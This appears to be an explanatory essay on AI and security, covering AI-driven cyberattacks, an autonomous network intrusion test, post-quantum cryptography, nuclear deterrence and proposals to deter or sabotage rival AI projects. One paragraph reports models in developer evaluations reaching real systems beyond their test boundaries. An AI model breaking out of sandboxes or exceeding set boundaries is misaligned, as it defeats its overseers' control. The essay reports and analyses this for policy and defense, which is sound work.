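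The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, and that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers often used defenders' own software for testing defenses, together with cheap, capable AI models that anyone can download.

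### When investment on both sides favors attackers first

AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to search for software flaws. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined who gains when both sides invest more in a conflict. They used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, they found that increasing investment favors the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high, a pattern they called offensive-then-defensive scaling.

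A small example shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and with each unit of effort, a searcher finds half of the flaws it has not yet found. Attackers and defenders search independently with equal effort. Defenders repair whatever they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they alone have found.

| Effort on each side | Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attackers find | Chance that there is at least one |
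|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 97% | 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 9% |

At low effort, the two sides find mostly different flaws, so more effort gives the attackers more flaws to exploit. At high effort, the defenders find nearly all of them. The danger peaks when each side finds half the flaws, and it stays high long afterwards. With five units of effort, the defenders have repaired 97 of the 100 flaws, but a single remaining flaw may be enough for an attacker.

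*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* applies this result to uses of AI that mainly scale up what people can already do, and AI searches for software flaws fit that description well. The result gives defenders a reason to continue when extra effort seems to be making things worse. It also means that stopping partway is especially harmful. If the defenders stop at one unit while the attackers continue to five, the attackers can use about 48 flaws, nearly twice as many as at the peak in the table.

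The example leaves out several things. Programmers keep adding new code with new flaws, so the defenders never finish. After they find a flaw, customers still have to install the repair. In the defenders' favor, the two sides may use similar AI models that find the same flaws, which would leave fewer flaws known only to the attackers.

### The defenders' head start

If defenders get the best AI models first, they may avoid much of the dangerous middle period. In the example, if the defenders have put in five units of effort and the attackers have put in one, the attackers have about 1.6 flaws that only they know about, compared with 25 if both sides have put in one. When the attackers catch up, the number rises only to three.

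Some developers have tried to give defenders this lead. When OpenAI announced in September that Astra would soon be broadly available, it said it would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies had published an open letter about the "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". They warned that organizations had only months to prepare, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. They also wrote that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years, and urged defenders to use the "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

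Companies that sell AI models have a commercial interest in saying their models help defenders, but the public record partly supports that claim. By late September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, and observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The finding was the same in early November, but later that month the NCSC reported more AI-assisted attacks. This sequence fits the idea that defenders had a head start that attackers are beginning to erode, although some of the AI-assisted attacks may have replaced attacks that people would otherwise have carried out by hand.

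A test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines AI models, shows that defenders have to prepare for models that can break into networks on their own. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps. The network followed many of the usual security recommendations and had no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reported on December 1 that the two OpenAI models had broken into the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. In April the institute had described the first success by any model on a much smaller and weakly defended network.

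GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said he and his colleagues had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

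The institute switched off the models' safeguards for the test. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test is therefore a poor guide to what a criminal could do with the public version. It is closer to showing what an attacker could do with a stolen copy against a company whose network nobody guards at night.

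The times also suggest how fast a shield has to be. A median run that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would end before 9:30 on Saturday morning. A team on duty around the clock would have about 15 hours to notice the intruder, but a team that returned on Monday would be two days late. Defenders with access to such a model could also run the same test on their own network for a few hundred dollars and repair whatever weaknesses it found.

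In developers' own security evaluations over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means, as Martin reported in September. Although this is not evidence that the models had goals of their own, it matters for defense against rogue systems because it shows that strong models can already get past the boundaries their developers set, often through simple weaknesses.

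### The unfinished switch to new cryptography

The largest repair now under way is to the mathematics that protects the internet. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret over an open connection and check each other's identity. Its older forms, mainly RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on problems that nobody has been able to solve in a practical amount of time. Quantum computers might eventually solve them, so the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published "post-quantum" standards that rely on different problems.

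AI has made the switch to post-quantum cryptography more urgent. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. Each company plans to move its own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

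The US government knew before the public did. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to switch to quantum-resistant encryption faster. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new systems of this kind must use quantum-resistant methods from January 1, and that an executive order earlier in the year had moved the deadline for completing the federal switch from 2035 to 2030. Google plans to finish in 2029. Eight large technology companies supported the government's advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). For several years, some systems will have the new protection while others rely on the old.

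During that time, spies can store messages they cannot yet read. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, in a passage quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Suppose a ministry needs its messages to stay secret for ten years, and an adversary will be able to break the old methods from the start of 2033. Every message the ministry sends from the start of 2023 until it switches to new methods is at risk. If it finishes switching at the end of 2030, eight years of messages are at risk, and if it finishes in mid-2027, four and a half years are. A faster switch does not protect messages the adversary has already collected.

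An adversary that wants to read messages has less incentive to attack early, because it can copy them now and decrypt them when it is able to. It does not have to break the old encryption methods before the switch to new ones is complete, though it still has a reason to collect as much as it can before the switch. Someone who wants to impersonate a bank's website does face a deadline, since a forged identity is useful only while other computers still accept the old methods.

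Unlike a software patch, the new standards do not help attackers against those who have not switched. NIST finished the first of them in 2024, and they contain no clue to the weaknesses that the AI companies found. The December announcements revealed a little more, because they told everyone that there were weaknesses to find. Tsai recorded that Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. A rival laboratory could use such a hint to decide where to look.

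Anthropic and OpenAI said they searched for weaknesses anyway because finding them early gives defenders time to act, and because "American labs are not the only research labs". In the patch example's terms, they believe d, the chance that someone else would find the flaw, is already high. If they are right, warning everyone was the safer choice even though it gave attackers a hint. But the public cannot check their judgment because the details are secret.

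The new post-quantum standards may have weaknesses too. Earlier that week, Anthropic had separately published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company said that the method did not break them in practice, but that it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run, according to Otto. Many internet connections now combine an older method with a post-quantum one, so an eavesdropper has to break both. Like a second layer of interceptors, this works as long as one layer holds. It will help less if the older method is the one with the newly discovered weaknesses.

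AI codebreaking has arrived at a fairly good time in one respect, because people are already replacing their old cryptography. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", unless AI undermines all the hard problems at once. Green was responding to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a new standard that no production system yet depended on. Researchers could reject or revise HAWK with little disruption, whereas a similar discovery ten years later might have forced the world to switch cryptography again.

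The switch therefore goes better if organizations also make their cryptography easy to replace, which security specialists call crypto-agility. A bank that can change its algorithms in a week would lose little if a new standard failed. An electricity company that builds the same algorithm into equipment it will use for 15 years and cannot update would be stuck with the weakness until it replaced the equipment.

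## Rival states and a shield built with AI

Repairing hospital software does not weaken any country's nuclear deterrent, but a government that helps hospitals do this with AI may use the same models to design interceptors, search satellite images for missile launchers and look for weak points in foreign military networks. A nuclear-armed rival cannot easily tell these uses apart, and it wants to keep its ability to retaliate with its own missiles.

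A rival state fears an unfinished missile shield because of what it may become. An advanced AI project can cause the same fear before anyone builds an interceptor, because the AI might eventually help its owner find the rival's hidden missiles, disrupt the orders to fire them and shoot down the few that remain.

### Three ways to weaken retaliation at once

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described weapons of this kind that advanced AI might make possible. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. Their list includes sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and expose submarines, software that locates every mobile launcher, deceptions that confuse an enemy's leaders, and a missile defense that stops all retaliation. They thought such weapons could give one country a "strategic monopoly".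 Other writers call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power for a state to impose its will on all others without fear of effective retaliation.

These weapons are more dangerous together than separately because their effects multiply. The number of warheads that land in retaliation roughly equals the size of the arsenal times the share that survives the first strike, times the share whose crews receive the order to fire, times the share that gets past the shield. The table applies this formula to a rival with 400 warheads.

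| What AI improves | Survive the strike | Receive the order | Get past the shield | Warheads landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 90% | 50% | 18 |
| Finding missiles | 2% | 90% | 50% | 3.6 |
| Disrupting command | 10% | 50% | 50% | 10 |
| The shield | 10% | 90% | 10% | 3.6 |
| All three | 2% | 50% | 10% | 0.4 |

An improvement in submarine hunting, hacking or interceptor design alone still leaves the attacker facing several nuclear explosions. With all three, the chance that at least one warhead lands is about one in three, if each warhead's fate is independent. The three have usually advanced separately, but an AI system that speeds up engineering in general could advance them all in the same few years.

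The multiplication can also help the rival. If the rival keeps more submarines at sea and raises the share of its warheads that survive from 2 to 20 percent, four warheads land instead of 0.4, even though the attacker keeps its other advantages.

### The case that AI could end deterrence

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), by the blogger pimpale, is the most detailed public argument that this could work. In its mid-2030s scenario, either the United States or China has a large lead in AI and attacks without warning in peacetime. Most nuclear weapons are then in places the attacker already knows, such as silos, airfields, submarine ports and the garrisons where mobile launchers are kept. Only a few submarines at sea are hidden.

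Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes. The victim's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response, and hackers could delay them further. The attacker's missile defense would then have to stop any surviving missiles launched in retaliation, which is why pimpale considers it the part that makes the plan viable.

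That defense would include about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, a number scaled up from a plan of the late 1980s called Brilliant Pebbles, which originally involved 10,000. If stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors spread around the Earth, stopping ten that a submarine fires in quick succession takes 100,000. Each would weigh about a metric ton, so launching them all would cost $10 billion at $100 per kilogram, a price that reusable rockets might eventually make possible. If AI and mass production cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, building them would cost another $10 billion.

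Both prices are guesses, and the total depends heavily on them. At $1,600 per kilogram, which pimpale gives as the current price, the launches alone would cost $160 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's average for Golden Dome's orbital interceptors was $22 million per satellite, about 110 times pimpale's combined $200,000. If pimpale were right about price and the budget office about coverage, the cost of engaging one more missile would fall from about $66 billion to $600 million. The cost-exchange ratio would fall from the 330 to 1 calculated earlier to 3 to 1, which a country much richer than its rival might well accept.

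In pimpale's forecast, the price of a ground-based interceptor also falls, from $70 million to about $3 million, and each carries many small kill vehicles. Hundreds of these could probably stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. Lasers in orbit would help by vaporizing some of the surface of each object in a cloud of decoys. The vapor would push a light decoy off course but hardly move a heavy warhead.

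Even this shield would probably fail against an undamaged Russian or Chinese arsenal, as pimpale accepts. It would be useful mainly against retaliation by an arsenal already damaged in a first strike. Building it would take three to five years, and other countries would be able to see it happening. Mass production also depends on know-how that factory workers learn by practice, which AI may be slow to replace. The software may be ready sooner than the post assumed. The post forecast that AI would complete multi-day tasks independently by the early 2030s, and the best models of late 2026 already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

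### The case that retaliation would survive

James Fearon, whose account of preventive war rests on the commitment problem, contends that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection Perry World House produced with RAND. He worries more that such AI could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people and undermine social cohesion. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he reasons that countries can thwart methods of ending mutual vulnerability with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

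Mobile launchers show how such a contest might go. Radar satellites can find a truck-sized launcher on an open road. The defender could turn remote roads into tunnels by covering them with metal mesh and opaque fabric. pimpale thinks this would take weeks or months and would block both radar and cameras. The attacker could then launch satellites that detect engine exhaust leaking from the tunnels, and the defender could respond by sealing the tunnels or using electric launchers. An attacker with better AI would think of each new move sooner, but it would still have to build and launch its satellites while the defender covered its roads.

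How many things would have to go right in a perfect first strike matters more than whether such a strike is conceivable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites forthcoming work in which Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to bring a decisive strategic advantage. The attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at the same time.

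Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks to keep hackers out. Delaney adds that secret attempts to disable the weapons themselves, perhaps with tiny drones that jam launch equipment, would probably miss some and leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

These arguments are persuasive about the AI systems and weapons that people can now describe, but less so about systems far more intelligent than people. Rendall and colleagues compare speculation about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They also point out that the fear of being disarmed could be dangerous even if unjustified, since a government that expects a first strike may be "quick on the trigger" in a crisis.

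### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A government that fears a rival's AI project could build more missiles, negotiate or damage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that such a government would act, and they proposed a system of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable its project before it succeeds.

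The attacks could escalate in steps. A government might begin by spying on an AI company's messages and staff, then secretly corrupt the data or computations used to train a model. If that failed, it could openly hack the cooling or power systems of data centers, and then destroy the buildings with missiles. The last step would be a wider conflict that threatened targets unrelated to AI.

The clearest trigger would be what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. The paper describes 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at about 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. Rivals would have two reasons to stop it, because the owner might succeed and dominate them, or lose control of the AI and endanger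 everyone.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify their data centers, leaving the centers open to sabotage. They compare this to the ABM Treaty, under which each superpower left itself open to the other's missiles. They also doubt that fortification would work, because putting a huge data center underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. They recommend building data centers far from cities, explaining in advance which acts would bring which responses, and allowing inspections. AI inspectors might eventually examine a secret project and report only whether it followed the rules.

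Mutual assured destruction threatens a country that has already attacked, while MAIM threatens a country that has only started to become powerful. MAIM is a standing threat of preventive attack, though its advocates hope hacking will be enough. Sabotage is much more tempting than war because the attacker loses much less. In the earlier example, a raid that meant losing 10 units was worthwhile whenever the danger exceeded 10 percent, compared with 60 percent for a war.

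### Objections, and the reply of September 2025

Some critics doubt that threatening to wreck a rival's AI program would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues argued that a government loses about as much by halting its program as by having a rival wreck it, so it may as well continue. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a similar point.

Suppose success is worth 100 to the government and the project costs 10. If rivals have an 80 percent chance of wrecking it, trying is still worth 10 on average (20 percent of 100, minus the cost of 10), so the government goes ahead. Sabotage has to succeed more than 90 percent of the time to deter it. If each successful attack also does 20 units of damage to other things the government values, trying is worth −6 on average at the same 80 percent chance, and the government stops. The threat therefore deters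 much better if rivals are ready to attack more than the project, but that also brings them closer to war.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND, Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could carry out the threat. He argues that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Each side would study the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia" and could easily mistake ordinary progress for a bid for dominance.

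In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to an earlier round of these objections in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal, and that agreed steps and inspections would at least give governments alternatives to a surprise attack.

They also denied that deterrence needs an exact red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line lies. Abecassis warned that an intelligence recursion could take days or weeks, and they replied that most projections put it at months to years. They added that a government that races anyway still has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research.

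The reply is strongest on red lines, since vague threats do restrain governments, but weaker on the danger of acting too early. A country facing a vague nuclear threat can avoid punishment by not attacking, but an AI company may approach a vague limit through routine work, without knowing that a foreign government is about to treat this as aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja propose continual discussion between governments, which would have to work before the threat became safe.

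Delaney divided the prediction into three claims and estimated the probability of each, given the ones before it. He put a 70 percent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He gave 60 percent to China then doing enough damage to delay American AI by six months, and 60 percent to the United States backing down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give the whole prediction a probability of about 25 percent. The other 75 percent includes cases where sabotage leads to escalation, so he did not conclude that it would be peaceful.

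### Whether to protect the data centers

Mazarr and Hendrycks disagree most sharply about defending AI projects themselves. Mazarr wants to disperse, harden and conceal data centers and keep spare capacity, so that nobody can cripple a country's AI in one attack. He compares these measures to the secure second-strike forces that kept the nuclear peace, while Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to missile defenses that remove a country's vulnerability.

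The nuclear debates suggest that protecting data centers can resemble either protecting missile silos or shielding cities, depending on how far apart the rivals are. Protecting silos was fairly safe because it preserved a country's ability to retaliate while leaving its cities exposed. Protecting data centers could likewise reassure two countries with roughly equal AI, since neither would fear losing its position overnight or need to attack first. But if one country is far ahead and its rival believes that sabotage is the last way to avoid domination, hardening the leader's data centers looks more like building a city shield, and the rival has a reason to attack before the work is finished.

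The safest time to build protection is therefore while the two countries are close in AI capability. pimpale estimates that the United States is currently about seven months ahead and thinks the lead could easily reverse.

### How an AI project differs from a missile shield

Missile defense is a reassuring precedent because nobody attacked an unfinished shield, but that outcome depended on conditions that may not hold for AI.

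| | Missile defense | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Years or decades | Possibly months for the AI, but years for most weapons it designs |
| Visibility of progress | Satellites can count silos, radars and interceptors | Satellites can see data centers, but not what the models in them can do |
| Ease of sabotage | Hard to do on a large scale without an open attack | Hackers or insiders might do it secretly |
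| Countermeasures | Familiar and often cheap | Familiar against interceptors, unknown against weapons nobody has invented |

The superpowers had time to bargain and build countermeasures because change was slow. An intelligence recursion could remove much of that time. Rivals would also have trouble following it because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and tests of AI are often imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was winning. One of them could even enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had compromised its systems.

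AI is easier to sabotage at present. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most of the computing happens in a few very large data centers, and security at most AI companies is lax. The chip supply is also fragile. According to pimpale, one Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company runs the main factories that make American-designed chips. The United States and China are both trying to bring production home, and pimpale expects them mostly to succeed by 2030, which would rule out some of the gentler ways to slow a rival.

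The differences matter most in the early stage, when AI is doing research. Once the owner starts to build weapons, the project is much more like a traditional shield. Factories, rockets and 100,000 satellites are slow to build and easy to see, and a rival can respond with decoys, antisatellite weapons and more warheads. But by then, as pimpale notes, attacking data centers no longer removes the danger, because the designs already exist.

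A rival relying on sabotage would thus have to act when it knew least about the threat, while one relying on countermeasures could wait until it saw what the owner was building. Waiting is the better choice if the weapons will take three to five years and the rival can respond within that time. Waiting is risky if the owner's AI can improve the weapons faster than the rival can adapt, which pimpale thinks likely, or if the decisive weapon turns out to be software.

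### When a promise of restraint would hold

The leading country could also try to convince its rival that it will not abuse its power. Patell and Guest studied this with a signaling game, a model in which one player has private information that the other tries to infer from the first player's behavior.

In the game, the leading state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not. The leader makes a promise with a penalty, m, which it will pay only if it breaks the promise. The rival then chooses whether to attack, which costs each side c. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage. It can keep its promise, which leaves both sides with a payoff of 0. Or it can dominate the rival, which then loses more than c. A restrained leader gains nothing from dominating. An aggressive one gains

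V − m

where V is the value it places on dominance. It therefore has no reason to break the promise only if m is at least as large as V.

Suppose an aggressive leader gains V = 200 by breaking its promise. With a penalty of 50, it still comes out 150 ahead, so a rival that thinks the leader is aggressive has no reason to trust it. A penalty of 200 removes the gain, and the rival can safely wait. The promise works by changing what an aggressive leader would later want to do. It does not reveal whether the leader is aggressive, because both types of leader want to avoid an attack and will make the same promise.

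Spending money in advance cannot prove that a government will keep its word. A government might scrap some expensive weapons to show good faith, but an aggressive leader would scrap them too, since it has even more to gain from avoiding a war. The weapons would be gone whether or not it later kept its word, so losing them would not affect that choice.

The penalty has to be enormous because dominance might be worth so much. Patell and Guest add that a sum that looks large today could be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. They also note that foreign governments would have little power to punish a country that dominated them. Leaders also change, and those who stay may want different things once they have overwhelming power.

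The United States could create a larger penalty for breaking its promise by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and using them over the internet. The host could seize or destroy the chips after a violation. An aggressive America might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. pimpale suggests storing something more useful to the rival, such as advanced missile designs or a copy of an AI model, which the rival would receive if the United States broke its promise.

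Partial reassurance may be enough if the rival is already uncertain. In the earlier example, a rival attacked if it put the danger above 60 percent, and three conditions that were each 90 percent likely put it at 73 percent. Here the conditions are that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the leader will gain it, and that the leader would use it. If reassurance lowers the probability of the last condition to 70 percent and leaves the other two unchanged, the rival's estimate of the danger falls to 57 percent, and it waits.

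Patell and Guest list several modest measures that together might have this effect. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, including a covert one. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. But people can often get around a model's instructions, and a rival could not easily check that the United States had no secret models without such instructions.

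### Weapons that can act only against aggression

A stronger guarantee would leave the leader unable to attack. Drexler proposed the idea in 1987 under the name "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their offensive use. Patell and Guest set out three conditions for active shields to reassure a rival:

- The rival has to be confident that the limits are real, that the owner cannot remove them, and that it is not secretly building replacements without them.
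- Active shields have to make up a large enough part of the owner's arsenal.
- Neither side can be able to trick the weapons about whether an attack has taken place.

Because of the second condition, converting only part of an arsenal does little to reassure a rival. Suppose a country has 2,000 warheads and its rival has 400 silos. A first strike with two warheads for each silo takes 800. If the country converts 1,000 warheads so that they can be used only after an attack on its territory, it still has 1,000 unrestricted ones, and the rival is in as much danger as before. The danger begins to fall only after the country has converted more than 1,200, or 60 percent. If a change of government stopped the conversion halfway, the country would have spent a great deal without making anyone safer.

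Interceptors would need a different limit, since they work equally well against accidental launches and retaliation. An interceptor that locked itself whenever its owner had fired first would still protect against accidents and attacks, but it would not protect the owner from retaliation for a first strike. A rival that trusted the lock would have much less reason to fear the interceptor.

The lock would have to determine who started a war, probably within minutes, using sensors that both sides would try to fool. An owner planning a first strike could feed it false evidence of an incoming attack, and a rival planning one could hide evidence of its own attack so that the shield stayed locked. Governments might also bargain for criteria that they secretly knew how to cheat. Patell and Guest think a simpler limit based on location would be easier to agree on and harder to cheat. For example,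 a missile could disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace. The United States already uses electronic locks to stop individual officers from using nuclear weapons without authorization, but these don't restrain the government, which holds the codes.

### Small steps, and the talks between Washington and Beijing

Much of this would be unnecessary if AI changed the balance of power slowly. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields. Scientists would still have to test discoveries and factories would still have to make products, so no country would suddenly gain control over the rest. He sees more danger in a series of separate threats, such as AI-assisted terrorism, which governments can meet by making their societies harder to damage.

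As with missile defenses, slow change would give rivals more room to bargain and no obvious last moment to attack. But small steps can add up to a large shift. Delaney warns that a leading state could expand its computing power in increments too small to provoke a response. A rival that waits for an unmistakable step may lose its chance to act, so a government that foresees this may set its limit at an arbitrary small step.

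Rendall and colleagues take no position on how fast AI will develop, but they give other reasons to doubt that a preventive war is likely. Many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage might not end a program, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over another's apparently harmless research. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Delaney adds that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun. Rendall and colleagues also find little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race might persuade it to start.

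Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss some of these dangers. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

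Rendall and colleagues think automatic firing may tempt weaker nuclear powers that fear losing ground. A promise of human control would address that risk, but it would do little about the fear of dominance, since a human could order a disarming strike too. To address that fear, the two governments would need limits that each could check, and they have not publicly announced any. Rendall and colleagues suggest starting with shared research on keeping AI under control, which would be easier. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks on American nuclear weapons because it did not want Soviet weapons to go off by mistake.
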